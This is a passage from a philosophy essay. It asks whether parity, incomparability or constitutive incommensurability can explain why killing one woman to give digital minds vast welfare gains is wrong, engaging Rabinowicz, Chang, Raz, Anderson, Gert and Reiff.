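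The same numbers work if "better" is vague and each rate is one way of making it precise. It is then indeterminate which option is better at 50,000, but S(n) is still definitely better at 2,000,000. The protection ends at the same point whether the hard cases in the middle are cases of parity or of vagueness.

Parity can also persist when an option gets worse. Suppose that in every permissible ordering, the badness of violations is proportional to their number. If the agent killed 49 women instead of one for the same 50,000 units, a person with a rate of 1,000 would require only 49,000 units, and so would still prefer the killings. A person with a rate of 500,000 would not. Killing 49 women would therefore also be on a par with refraining, although it is worse than killing one for the same gain, so the insensitivity that protects the first victim from small increases in the gain does not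 protect the other 48.

The model is disputed. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz (2012) concedes that his original version faces several objections and hopes to meet them by reinterpreting preference. Chang rejects the more basic idea that comparisons of value are judgements about which preferences are correct. If she is right, the permissible orderings do not explain what parity is, but we can still use them to work out what follows from parity when people may reasonably weigh the same considerations differently.

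### Exchange rates without an upper limit

A defender of dignity can make the second premise false by removing the upper bound, so that every finite rate from 1,000 upwards is permissible. At n = 2,000,000, a person with a rate of 3,000,000 prefers R, while a person with a rate of 1,000 still prefers S(n). The same happens at any n above 1,000, since there is always a permissible rate above n and another below it. S(n) is therefore never better than R, but it is also not worse when n is above 1,000.

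Philosophers have considered a similar possibility in response to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population of lives barely worth living. One argument for it moves between the two through a series of populations, each larger than the one before and with slightly worse lives. If every step is an improvement, the last population is the best. Parfit responded that some neighbours in the series may be only imprecisely equal, in which case not every step is an improvement. Since the argument lets each new population be as large as one likes, this response works only if there is a step at which no increase in size would make the next population better.

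In *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, Rabinowicz (2022) finds this response attractive but says that it requires "persistent" incommensurability, which he calls highly atypical. He thinks parity can explain persistent incommensurability if people may permissibly have opposing preferences about the populations. The unlimited exchange rates provide the same kind of explanation for the standard case. Persistent parity is therefore coherent, but it differs from parity between careers or artists, and these familiar examples do little to support it.

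Unlimited rates also have a consequence that many defenders of dignity would dislike. For every n, some permissible ordering favours R, but no single one favours R at every n. Each permissible ordering has a finite rate, even if it is a trillion, and favours S(n) once n exceeds it. The woman's defender, who would refuse at every n, therefore has an impermissible preference. It would be strange to allow every finite rate, however high, yet forbid people to think that no rate is high enough. There might be a reason to stop there, but it would have to come from something other than parity.

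Parity persists if we add even one lexical ordering to the original range of permissible orderings. A lexical ordering ranks options first by violation, and by welfare only when the violations are equal.

| Permissible orderings | n = 100 | n = 50,000 | n = 2,000,000 | n = one trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from 1,000 to 1,000,000 | R is better | On a par | S(n) is better | S(n) is better |
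| Every finite rate from 1,000 up | R is better | On a par | On a par | On a par |
| Rates from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and a lexical ordering | R is better | On a par | On a par | On a par |
| Lexical orderings only | R is better | R is better | R is better | R is better |

The two middle rows give the same results for different reasons. With unlimited finite rates, there are always people whose rate is higher than the gain on offer, and they prefer R. With the mixed set, everyone who has a finite rate prefers S(n) once n passes a million, so parity depends entirely on those who accept the lexical ordering. This brings lexical priority back in as a ranking that people may accept but don't have to. R and S(n) are still on a par by Rabinowicz's definition, but if nobody could reasonably accept the lexical ordering, S(n) would be better at two million units.

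Qizilbash makes a related complaint that Parfit appears to count incommensurability twice by using both imprecise equality and discontinuity, the idea that enough of one good outranks any amount of another. It would likewise be a mistake to cite parity and the lexical ordering as separate protections for the woman in the mixed set, since above a million units parity exists only because of the lexical ordering.

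Two options can also be on a par whether few or most of the permissible orderings favour one of them. If the rates in the original range are evenly spread, about 5 per cent of them favour S(n) at 50,000 units and about 90 per cent at 900,000, yet the options are on a par in both cases. Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* introduces degrees by which one thing can approach being better than another, and these would apply naturally here. In all but the last row of the table, raising n can turn an ordering towards S(n) but never against it. A defender who relies on persistent parity should accept that the case for R weakens as the gain grows, even if it never disappears.

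If she wants R to be better at every n, she has to claim that only lexical orderings are permissible, so that anyone who would prefer S(n) for a large enough n is making a mistake. This is lexical priority, and it makes parity unnecessary. Her reason for it must concern the outcomes themselves, and must count against that preference even if lightning had killed the woman. Rabinowicz notes that a preference may be required for reasons unrelated to the value of what is preferred, including deontological ones. If she says that nobody may prefer S(n) because killing the woman is wrong, she may have given the agent a good reason to refrain, but she has not shown that the outcome of S(n) is worse.

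Alternatively, she can give up the claim that R is better and accept that the options are on a par at every n above 1,000. This avoids the conclusion that a large enough gain makes the killing an improvement. But preferring S(2,000,000) to R is then no longer a mistake about how good the two outcomes are. If the agent must still refrain, the reason must concern what the agent may do to the woman.

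## Whether incomparability forbids a sacrifice or only permits refusing it

A defender of dignity might accept that R and S(n) stay unranked above a thousand units or so, whether on a par or incomparable, and still hope to rule out the killing. Whether she can depends on how the value of the options affects what the agent may choose.

### Three rules of choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule called *optimization*, under which a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. Neither S(2,000,000) nor R is at least as good as the other, so the agent cannot justify choosing either.

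The economist Amartya Sen contrasts this with *maximization*, which requires only that no alternative is better than the chosen option. Neither option is better here, so maximization permits the agent to kill the woman or leave her alone. Raz similarly holds that when people have reasons to choose each of the unranked options, reason supports either choice.

Under *comparativism*, Chang's own rule, a choice is justified only if a positive relation holds between the options. Parity is such a relation, so if R and S(n) are on a par, the agent may plausibly do either. If they are incomparable, she has no justified choice.

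| Rule | If R and S(n) are on a par | If they are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Neither is justified | Neither is justified |
| Maximization | Both are justified | Both are justified |
| Comparativism | Both are justified | Neither is justified |

No combination forbids the killing while permitting the agent to refrain. If S(n) is unranked against R, then R is also unranked against S(n), so a rule must give both options the same verdict unless it draws on some further difference between them.

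Two of the rules leave the killing unjustified, but that doesn't help the woman, because they leave refraining unjustified too and the agent has to do one or the other. If "unjustified" meant "wrong", the agent would face a moral dilemma like the one in *Sophie's Choice*, where a concentration camp guard orders a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and she will lose both if she refuses. But few people who believe in dignity think that the agent does wrong by leaving the woman alone.

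Chang interprets the lack of justification differently. When two options are equally good, people "pick" one, which is arbitrary but still within the scope of practical reason, because reason supports taking either. When the options are incomparable, reason supports neither, and people can only "plump" for one. She compares plumping to the radically free choices Jean-Paul Sartre described, which are made without guidance from reasons or values. On this view, an agent who kills the woman for an incomparable gain has not acted against reason, because reason supported neither option.

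Chang also tries to explain why maximization appeals to people. It seems natural that an option is justified if no stronger reason defeats it. She answers that incomparable options were never in competition. People may be thinking of limited systems of rules such as the law, which allows people to brush their teeth as often as they like simply because it doesn't regulate brushing. Practical reason covers everything people intentionally do, so no intentional act is justified merely by falling outside its scope. This is a fair challenge to Sen and Raz, but a defender of dignity gains little if Chang is right, because the killing would no longer be permitted but would not be forbidden either.

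A rule that tests each option separately could treat them differently. Satisficers, for example, hold that people may choose any option that is good enough. R may well be good enough, but so may an outcome with two million extra good years. A satisficer who thinks the killing disqualifies that outcome would need to explain why.

Moving from the value of outcomes to the strength of reasons does not help either. Andersson and Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability* that one reason may also be neither stronger than, weaker than, nor equally as strong as another, and the advice to do what one has most reason to do then gives no guidance.

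### The argument from failed justification

There is a better argument for the woman, which treats the two options differently from the start:

1. A grave violation is forbidden unless something justifies it.
2. Only a consideration that defeats the reason against the violation can justify it.
3. A gain that leaves S(n) unranked against R does not defeat that reason.
4. Therefore, if S(n) and R are unranked, the agent may not choose S(n).

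This is closer to how people think about violations. A surgeon who takes a stranger's kidney without asking needs a much better defence than that the result is neither better nor worse than if he had left her alone. If R and S(n) stay unranked at every n above a thousand, then on this argument the killing is forbidden at all of them, even though R is not the better outcome.

But someone who speaks for the digital minds can construct a parallel argument:

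1. Withholding an enormous benefit is forbidden unless something justifies it.
2. Only a consideration that defeats the reason to provide the benefit can justify withholding it.
3. Sparing the woman does not defeat that reason, because R and S(n) are unranked.
4. Therefore, the agent may not choose R.

If both arguments are sound, everything the agent can do is forbidden. The defender of dignity must therefore find a flaw in the second argument that the first does not share.

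Withholding a benefit sometimes seems to need a justification, though the agent might deny this. Suppose she could give digital minds a billion good years by pressing a button, without anyone sacrificing anything, and she can't be bothered. It seems she should have a reason for refusing. The obligation may be weaker than if the button relieved torment, but it's hard to believe there is none.

Rejecting the second premise is more promising. Perhaps withholding a benefit only requires a reason that is not defeated by the reason for providing it. The woman's claim not to be killed can meet that condition even if R and S(n) are incomparable. Harming her, by contrast, would require a reason that defeats her claim. This gives the desired verdict, but it assumes a difference between harming and not benefiting that does not follow from incomparability.

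How much incomparability still contributes depends on the strength of this asymmetry. If the asymmetry is modest, so that a killing is justified when it makes the outcome better, incomparability matters because it prevents S(n) from ever being better. If the asymmetry is strong enough to forbid the killing even when the outcome is better, the woman is protected whether or not the options are comparable.

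The modest version would also allow the agent to commit one such killing herself to prevent five, because dignity would be at stake on both sides and one killing would surely be a better outcome than five. Many people who regard persons as inviolable would not allow this. They need the stronger version, which is based on what people may do to one another.

### Requiring and justifying strength

In *Brute Rationality*, Joshua Gert distinguishes two roles that a reason can play, which lets us state the asymmetry more exactly. A reason can *justify* an action, making it permissible when it would otherwise be irrational, or it can *require* one. Running into a burning house would normally be irrational, for example, but the chance to save a stranger justifies it. Someone who stays outside need not be irrational either, so the reason to save the stranger may have great justifying strength and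 little requiring strength.

Gert holds that a very strong justification for an action does not by itself make the action required. He also concludes, in *Fitting the view into the contemporary debate* (Gert 2009), that people need not always act on the stronger of two opposed reasons, whether "stronger" refers to justifying or requiring strength. Gert is writing about rational action, so applying the distinction to morality extends his view.

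In the moral version, let q be the requiring strength of the reason against killing the woman, and let j(n) be the justifying strength of a gain of n units. The agent may kill her only if j(n) is at least q, and must kill her only if the gain's requiring strength exceeds the justifying strength of the reason to spare her. If gains to others have no requiring strength, the agent may refrain however large n is. This answers the argument for the digital minds without appealing to incomparability.

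It does not follow that the agent must refrain. Suppose the killing is justified once the gains have a justifying strength of q = 1,000,000, and each good year adds one point. At n = 2,000,000 the gain justifies the killing but does not require it. The woman's defender wanted to show that the killing is forbidden, but on these numbers the agent may either kill or refuse. To forbid the killing at every n, the defender has to claim that j(n) never reaches q, either because the justifying strength of the gains has a limit below q or because welfare cannot justify this kind of act at all.

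She could also say that j(n) and q are incomparable. The gain's justifying strength would then be neither at least as great as q nor less than q. The killing would be allowed if the test is "permitted unless the reason against it is stronger", but not if the test is "forbidden unless the reason for it is at least as strong". The second test again assumes that the burden of justification falls on doing harm.

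In *Requiring and justifying*, Gert presents his distinction between requiring and justifying strength as a better explanation than incommensurable reasons for cases in which people may rationally go either way. He also prefers it to "exclusionary permissions", Raz's name for permissions to disregard certain reasons. *Perform a Justified Option* (Gert 2014) again uses the two strengths to explain why people typically have so many rational options. If he is right, the freedom to refuse S(n) is no evidence that R and S(n) are unranked.

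The distinction may describe the asymmetry without explaining it. The agent who couldn't be bothered to press the button seems to have done something wrong, which suggests that gains to others have at least some moral requiring strength. If that strength grows without limit as n grows, it may eventually exceed the justifying strength of the reason to spare the woman, and the agent would then have to kill her. A defender of dignity must explain why this cannot happen.

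### A chain of permitted swaps

Someone who holds only that we may refuse S(n) still faces a problem about choices over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Raz's two careers. A woman gives up a legal career for a musical one that is unranked against it. She then exchanges the musical career for a legal career that is slightly worse than her first but also unranked against the musical one. Finally, she exchanges that for a slightly worse musical career. If people may always choose either of two unranked options, every step is permitted, yet she ends up with a worse musical career than the one she gave up. She might then pay a little to get the better one back, which would leave her with the same musical career as before and less money.

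In the standard case, a similar chain of choices can happen before the killing. Suppose that on Monday the agent could leave things as they are (R), but instead signs an order for S(2,000,000) to take effect on Friday. On Tuesday she can cancel the order, but cancelling disrupts the computers and deprives the digital minds of ten good years. This outcome, R⁻, is worse than R, but ten years are too few to make it worse than S(2,000,000), so under maximization she may cancel. She has then moved from R to R⁻ by two permitted steps, although she could have kept R by not signing. If she signs and cancels a hundred times, the minds lose a thousand good years and nobody gains anything.

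One reply, which the encyclopedia associates with Nien-hê Hsieh, is that the reasons for choosing an option often count against abandoning it. A person who keeps switching between two careers has neither, and success in music depends on persistence. After some years as a musician, she may also value music in a way that makes it the better option for her. This reply is convincing for careers, but it doesn't extend to killing someone, because killing isn't an ongoing project that benefits from persistence.

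Chang appeals to commitment more generally. She distinguishes "given" reasons, which depend on normative facts, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by an act of will. When options are on a par and the given reasons cannot guide a choice, a person can commit herself to one option, which creates a reason to stick with it. If the agent commits herself to R on Monday, she never signs the order, so the chain never starts.

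But if the agent commits herself to S(2,000,000), Chang's account seems to give her a new reason to go through with the killing. A simple rule of resoluteness forbids people to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down, and its result is even stranger. The agent turned down R on Monday, and R⁻ is worse than R, so she may not cancel on Tuesday. She must let the woman die on Friday to avoid an inconsistency that would deprive the digital minds of ten good years, a requirement that nobody who cares about dignity could accept.

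Broome's reply works better here. He thinks that people who choose law over music have also decided against any worse musical career, but can change their minds if they repudiate the earlier decision. They may end up worse off than they could have been, but he thinks this is irrational only if they endorse both decisions at the same time. The agent can therefore cancel the order, provided she now thinks she was wrong to sign it. On Broome's view, she may save the woman, but an agent who first chose R may equally repudiate that decision and sign.

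### Greedy neutrality

Broome also identifies a problem that can arise in a single choice. Many people think that adding a happy person to the world is neutral, making the world neither better nor worse. One interpretation is that the world with the extra person is unranked against the world without her. Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy", because it cancels other things that are clearly good or bad.

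Suppose that adding a child who will have seventy good years is neutral in this sense, and so is adding a child who will have sixty. Suppose also that if the child with seventy good years is born, a neighbour loses ten. If a year counts the same whoever lives it, this outcome is exactly as good as one in which the child has sixty good years and the neighbour loses nothing. It is therefore unranked against the original world, in which there was no child. But it differs from that world only by a supposedly neutral addition and a loss to the neighbour, and one would expect these together to make it worse.

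S(n) can absorb losses in a similar way. A power failure that destroys half a million good years of digital life plainly makes things worse. But if the failure is a side effect of S(2,000,000), the net gain is still 1,500,000 good years, and the outcome is unranked against R. For any finite loss, some n is large enough for S(n) to absorb it. Under maximization, the agent may choose S(2,000,000) with the power failure, even though she has killed a woman and caused the failure and cannot say that the outcome is better than if she had done neither.

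A defender of unranked options can reply that an unranked option can still have value. S(2,000,000) contains a great good, two million years of happy life, as well as a great wrong, so it isn't surprising that some of the good can make up for the power failure. The word "neutral" is misleading because it suggests a value of zero, and adding zero to something bad would leave it bad.

I think this reply removes much of the mystery about losses, but neutrality swallows gains as well.

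Suppose S(2,000,000) also yields a cure that gives a million living people forty more good years each. On its own, the cure would make the world much better. But its benefit is added welfare, and by hypothesis no amount of welfare makes the killing an improvement, so the package with the cure is still unranked against R. People who think that no gain could outweigh the killing will not mind that the welfare never makes the package better than R, but they also have to accept that it is enough to cancel a power failure.

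### Opaque sweetening

Risk creates a further problem, which Caspar Hare introduced in 2010 as "opaque sweetening". Suppose a coin toss will determine whether a laboratory carries out S(n), with n at two million, and the agent can only choose between two wirings of the machine. The second wiring gives the digital minds one extra good year whichever way the coin lands.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
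| First wiring | R | S(n) |
| Second wiring | S(n) and one extra good year | R and one extra good year |

The woman has a one-in-two chance of dying under either wiring, and the minds do slightly better under the second, so it seems obvious that the agent should choose the second. But its outcome will be unranked against R if the coin lands heads, and against S(n) if it lands tails. The agent therefore knows in advance that the second wiring will not turn out better than the first would have. Some philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield, conclude that the agent need not prefer it.

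Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the obvious answer. One opposing argument is that people may always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information. They reply with a choice between a small bonus if a coin lands heads and the same bonus if it lands tails. People should be indifferent between the two bets until they learn how the coin landed, even though they will not be indifferent afterward.

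Their positive argument begins with a claim about swapping prizes. Suppose three states are equally likely, and consider these four gambles, where S(0) means killing the woman for no gain at all:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | R | S(n) | S(0) |
| Gamble 2 | S(0) | S(n) | R |
| Gamble 3 | S(n) | S(0) | R |
| Gamble 4 | S(n) | R | S(0) |

Each gamble is the previous one with S(0) swapped with either R or S(n). S(0) is no better than either in any respect, so comparing it with them raises no problem of incommensurability, and it shouldn't matter which state it falls in. The agent should therefore be indifferent between the first gamble and the last. Both have the same outcome in state 3, and if she ignores that state, she should also be indifferent between "R in state 1, S(n) in state 2" and the reverse. (Francis and Gustafsson's own example uses an apple,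 an orange and poison.) So it makes no difference whether the killing happens on heads or tails, and the second wiring is better because of the extra year.

The argument assumes that rational preferences are transitive and that people choosing between two gambles should ignore states in which both have the same outcome. Both assumptions have critics, but they are more widely accepted than the claim that the agent may be indifferent to the extra year.

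Rabinowicz also rejects the state-by-state reasoning, and his model of permissible preferences shows how the second wiring can be better. Take any permissible exchange rate r, and let R have the value 0, so that S(n) has the value n − r. If each permissible ordering ranks gambles by their expected value, then

value of the first wiring = ½(n − r),

value of the second wiring = ½(n − r + 1) + ½(1) = ½(n − r) + 1.

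The second wiring is better by one unit at every r, so every permissible ordering ranks it higher, even though the orderings rank R and S(n) differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on cases of this kind, but a believer in dignity has no special reason to resist choosing the second wiring, because it does not raise the woman's risk of being killed.

### The dominance argument

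Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related puzzle to argue against incomparability itself in *Share the Sugar*, later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024). Their main example concerns two people who may each become an artist or a banker, but the argument also applies to two laboratories that each face the standard case, with a different woman and different digital minds. One coin toss decides what both laboratories do.

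| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions | The first refrains, the second kills | The first kills, the second refrains |
| Same instructions | Both refrain, and one mind has an extra good year | Both kill |

With opposite instructions, there is always one killing and one gain of n units. With the same instructions, there are either no killings and almost no gain, or two killings and twice the gain. If R and S(n) are unranked, each of these last two outcomes is plausibly unranked against one killing with one gain. So no outcome of the lottery with the same instructions is better than any outcome of the lottery with opposite instructions. The lottery with the same instructions is therefore not better, by a principle Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance.

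Under either lottery, each woman has a one-in-two chance of being killed, and each digital mind has the same chance of its large gain. The second lottery also gives one mind a chance of an extra good year. A principle called Personal Good implies that a lottery is better if it gives some individuals clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The second lottery is therefore better, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

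Hare's puzzle depended on comparing the two wirings separately for heads and for tails. This puzzle is harder to dismiss, because every outcome of one lottery is unranked against every outcome of the other, however the coin lands. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts such unranked options and some modest background assumptions must give up Negative Dominance or Personal Good.

Some egalitarians reject Personal Good because it is based on each person's chances, regardless of how equal the final result is. Another objection is that a chance may not be good for someone if nothing comes of it. Neither objection has much to do with incomparability, and Tarsney and colleagues think people who believe in incomparability would more naturally reject Negative Dominance.

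Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample to Negative Dominance. Someone can choose either a job with a $160,000 salary and 35 days of holiday, or a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first job is better on average in both respects. A person who values money and holidays in proportion to their amount could reasonably prefer the first job to the mystery package, even if she does not prefer it to either of the two possible packages alone. Negative Dominance would forbid this preference.

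Tarsney and colleagues also suggest a weaker principle for those who understand unranked options in terms of several admissible rankings. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, though not necessarily the same outcome each time. The two laboratories satisfy this condition. People with an exchange rate below n rank two killings with two gains above one killing with one gain, while people with a higher rate rank no killings above one. The weaker principle therefore allows the second lottery to be better.

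The argument is thus less damaging to unranked options than it first appears. Tarsney and colleagues also show that the two principles can conflict when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, even if every outcome has a definite rank, which is independent evidence against holding both without restriction. Someone who insists on both in finite cases must rank R and S(n), but she could still rank R higher at every n. Two refrainings would then be better than one killing, so Negative Dominance would allow the second lottery to be better, though rankings of this kind have their own difficulties with risk.

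## Refusing to compare as part of respecting someone

Someone who cares about the woman in the standard case may refuse to say how R and S(n) compare because they think there is something wrong with asking. Joseph Raz gives the best-known defence of this refusal in a discussion of marriage and friendship.

### Money for a month apart

Suppose a stranger offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and would resent the suggestion that they might accept, yet many of them would take a well-paid job that kept them away from home for longer. Psychologists have studied the kind of outrage that the stranger's offer provokes in experiments.

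Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reports that Raz explains the difference by what the two choices symbolise. Raz thinks companionship competes legitimately with work and other parts of life, and people may strike their own balance. But social conventions also shape what a marriage is, and under those conventions taking cash for not seeing one's spouse shows a lack of loyalty. Chang gives parallel cases. Many people would refuse any sum to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount on rescuing a sailor from a sunken submarine. Most would not accept a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen, yet many accept higher wages for working with one.

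Chang reconstructs the next step as an argument by elimination, with friendship in place of marriage. Refusing the money expresses a high regard for the friend, so it must rest on some belief about how friendship and money compare. The belief that friendship is worse than money, or only equally good, could not support such regard. Nor can the belief be that friendship is better, because people who held it should be happy to buy friends at a good price, and they refuse that too. The only belief left is that friendship and money are unranked, or "incommensurable" in Raz's sense.

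Raz concludes that the belief that friendship and money cannot be compared "is itself a qualification for having certain relations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his view, someone who thinks that enough money would make up for losing a friend is not really capable of friendship. Philosophers call this *constitutive incommensurability*, because refusing to rank the two goods is part of what makes the relationship a friendship.

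Raz does not think that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and he denies that they are. Their lives are poorer in some respects and richer in others. They make no mistake as long as they realise that their attitude rules out friendship.

### From companionship to dignity

A defender of dignity might similarly say that someone who asks how many good years would make up for killing the woman has already stopped respecting her, whatever figure he arrives at. This explains why setting the figure very high, even at a billion good years, doesn't restore that respect and would hardly reassure her.

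But respect for persons differs from friendship, because nobody has to be friends with anyone in particular. If a man prefers money to companionship, Raz can say that he has chosen a different kind of life. A man who kills the woman for the sake of S(n) may well have lost the capacity to respect people, but it would be absurd to say only that he has chosen a different kind of life, because his choice also ended hers. The defender needs to add that everyone owes the woman respect, including people who don't care about having that attitude. The defence depends mostly on this addition, which doesn't follow from the claim that dignity and welfare are unranked.

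The disrespect probably does not lie in comparing, either. A researcher who kills the woman without giving her a thought makes no comparison, but he treats her at least as badly as one who agonises over the figures. Conversely, a member of an ethics committee may carefully compare S(n) with R at many values of n and conclude each time that R is better. It is hard to see how she has wronged anyone.

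The gains in S(n) also differ from money. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, points out that money is only worth what people can do with it. Weighing a friendship against a yacht may be insulting, but if a million dollars would pay for an operation that saves your mother's life, you ought to value the money above the friendship. The good years in S(n) are less urgent than the operation, but they are very different from a yacht, and refusing to weigh them could itself seem disrespectful to the minds who would enjoy them.

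### Anderson's modes of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues from the ways people value things, rather than from what they must believe to be friends. On her view, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and people can value something by loving, respecting, honouring or admiring it, or simply by using it. Since it is fitting to respect a person and to use a tool, valuing a person properly takes a different attitude from the one we have to a tool, not more of the same attitude.

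Anderson is a pragmatist about value, and thinks that a judgement about how two goods compare is true or false only if it serves some practical function. If there is no good reason to compare the goods, there is no fact about which is better. Strictly speaking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this makes it indeterminate, rather than false, that one is better.

Comparing goods is sometimes merely silly, as ranking every work of art ever made would be. Sometimes people do better to follow a whim, as when deciding how to spend a free Sunday. The argument that matters for dignity is that some goods play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them directly makes no sense. Suppose you can save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says you should ask what you owe your mother and what you owe your friend, without weighing which is more valuable.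 In her terms, money has a weight, while people have a status that requires us to give each of them their due.

In the standard case, this would mean asking what the agent owes the woman and the digital minds. If the agent owes the woman protection from being killed, and owes the minds no benefit that requires a killing, the agent must choose R. This is an attractive way to reach the verdict, but it relies on a view about the agent's obligations and would give the same verdict even if S(n) were the better outcome.

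Chang objects that almost any comparison can have a point in some situation. The judge of a youth art contest might have to compare doggerel with subway graffiti, even if that comparison may otherwise be silly. The same is true of R and S(n). If lightning might kill the woman and benefit the minds, whoever has to decide whether to repair the lightning conductor has a reason to ask whether that would be a better outcome, even if the question may otherwise seem pointless.

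Chang also thinks that Anderson expects too much of a comparison. A comparison needs no common unit, and one thing can be better than another in quality without containing a greater amount of anything. Comparing options also does not commit anyone to maximising value or to judging acts only by their consequences. Without these assumptions, the difference between status and weight no longer shows that a person and a sum of money are incomparable. In the case of the mother and the friend, Chang thinks you should clearly give up the friendship, because your mother's life is more valuable. Anderson objects that this leaves out what you owe to each of them. Chang accepts that such details matter, but thinks the life still has greater merit when other things are on a par.

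### Emphatic comparisons

Chang replies to Raz that someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar is surely still capable of being a friend, whereas someone who would give up the friendship for a dollar is not. She also asks readers to imagine that they have never wondered whether friendship and money are comparable. It would be strange if their answer now determined whether they had ever had any friends.

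Saying that two things are unranked is also the wrong way to express high regard for one of them, because it favours neither. People who call friendship and money "incomparable" may instead mean that friendship is incomparably *better*, as a music lover might call a great performance incomparable.

Chang suggests that people are reluctant to buy friends partly because nobody can buy a friendship ready-made. A lonely person with a yacht might gladly offer it to God in exchange for a life with a friend in it, and probably should. In earlier work, Chang also mentions a woman who spends her life savings on adopting a child and can still love the child as any other parent would. Raz himself admits that people might rank avoiding the exchange first, having the friend second and having the money third. Someone with this ranking would neither sell a friend nor buy one. Raz denies only that the ranking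 reflects how people actually value friendship.

Chang calls friendship *emphatically* better than money. One thing is emphatically better than another if it is better and would stay better however much the other improved in its own kind. A close friendship, for example, might be better than a million dollars and remain better no matter how many dollars are added. But a superficial friendship with the local butcher, consisting of slightly forced remarks about the weather, may well be worth less than a million dollars. Emphatic betterness therefore holds between particular goods and does not imply that every friendship outranks every sum of money.

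In the standard case, R is emphatically better than S(n) if

R is better than S(n), and R is better than S(m) for every m greater than n.

The woman's defender wants this ranking. It also lets a large gain outweigh a trivial violation, such as reading a line of a stranger's diary. The relation is very close to Griffin's discontinuity, and it still needs a justification. Chang reports Griffin's suspicion that rankings such as Tribe's, which places limbs above chocolate, depend on the limits of human experience. An immortal whose delight in food never faded might reasonably give up a little toe for it, and digital minds might also lack these human limits. A killing is far worse than the loss of a toe, but a critic can still ask whether R seems emphatically better only because people cannot imagine gains this large.

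Chang has another objection to Raz, which is more serious for dignity than for friendship. Raz's account makes incomparability relative to the conventions people take part in, so friendship and money could be incomparable for you but comparable for me. If dignity worked this way, a slave trader whose society bought and sold people could say that persons and money are comparable for him. The woman's protection would then depend on the conventions of whoever wanted to experiment on her.

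Chang also doubts that any rule forbids comparison. Suppose someone offers her a million dollars to chop weeds in the Australian outback, knowing that accepting will end her closeness with her friend Eve. The work is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and teaches her nothing useful. Most people would see nothing wrong with considering the offer, although it hardly differs from a direct offer of cash to end the friendship. There may still be a rule against accepting. Chang thinks that a good that people were forbidden to reason about would be like a black box they could not see out of, which she considers morally dangerous. Defenders of dignity have a practical reason to agree, since they cannot persuade anyone to reject S(n) if they may not discuss it.

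### Incommensurability as a presupposition

Raz and Anderson argue from particular relationships and attitudes, while Reiff (2014), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, argues that "morality as we know it" would not exist unless people took many important values to be unranked. He thinks this assumption cannot be morally true or false. He compares it to H. L. A. Hart's rule of recognition, which determines what counts as law in a society. Officials can accept or reject that rule, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is legally correct.

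Reiff imagines a world in which all values are commensurable and resources are unlimited. A wrongdoer there can always compensate his victim in full, which by definition leaves her indifferent between suffering the wrong with compensation and not suffering it. Even a murderer could arrange for a duplicate to replace his victim and give the duplicate something extra. The wrongdoer would then have no reason to refrain, and morality would only specify how much compensation each wrong requires. But most people think that torture is wrong even if the torturer fully compensates the victim. Reiff concludes that they already presuppose incommensurability.

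Reiff thinks that killing someone isn't harmless just because the victim can be replaced. In the film *The Prestige*, a magician tests a machine that creates a perfect duplicate of him, and then shoots the duplicate. Reiff regards this as murder, since the duplicate had a future of his own and no chance to object. The same reasoning seems to protect a digital mind that has a thousand identical copies.

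The argument from compensation is open to doubt, because a fully compensated act might still be wrong. Suppose a man takes a banknote from a sleeping woman's purse and leaves another of the same value, plus a small sum for her trouble. She may be indifferent when she finds out, but he still needed her permission. Reiff thinks that if the two outcomes are morally equivalent, even someone who believes in duties and rights could not explain why one should prefer to refrain. The explanation may be that the purse was hers, so she had the right to decide.

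S(n) also differs from the case Reiff describes because the units go to other minds, so the woman receives no compensation. She would therefore have a complaint even if every loss could be compensated. A utilitarian would dismiss that complaint even if nothing could compensate her for her loss.

Reiff accepts that a harm beyond compensation may be morally required, as when imprisonment takes away freedom that nothing replaces. To tell which of these harms are wrong, he proposes criteria that do not depend on comparing outcomes. He treats the refusal to sell one's child as a side constraint of the kind Nozick defended, which rules out treating the relationship as something to buy or sell. Parents who pay a ransom do not violate this constraint, because the kidnapper has set the price, but they would if they haggled over a sum they could afford. Reiff thinks that taking a better-paid job far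 from one's child does not show that selling a child also involves a comparison, because a parent who takes the job has not tried to transfer the relationship to anyone else.

A similar constraint could forbid killing the woman for gains to others. Reiff admits nobody has worked out a full set of criteria, though he thinks people apply them intuitively, much as they recognise that a joke is funny. His view also leaves the defender without a reply to anyone who rejects the presupposition. He assumes that people have reason to accept it because morality helps them cooperate, but he allows consequentialists to reject it if they are willing to live with the results, as a utilitarian who is ready to carry out S(n) clearly is.

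### An institution that has to decide

Now suppose a public agency will decide between R and S(n). It has no spouse or friends, so it loses nothing if its attitudes make it unfit for companionship. It also compares lives with other goods as part of its work. Chang mentions the question of whether Russia spent enough trying to save a submarine crew, and Ford's choice between Pinto designs, one of which would save $100 million but make deaths significantly more likely. Someone has to decide how much safety to pay for, and they cannot decide that if they refuse to compare.

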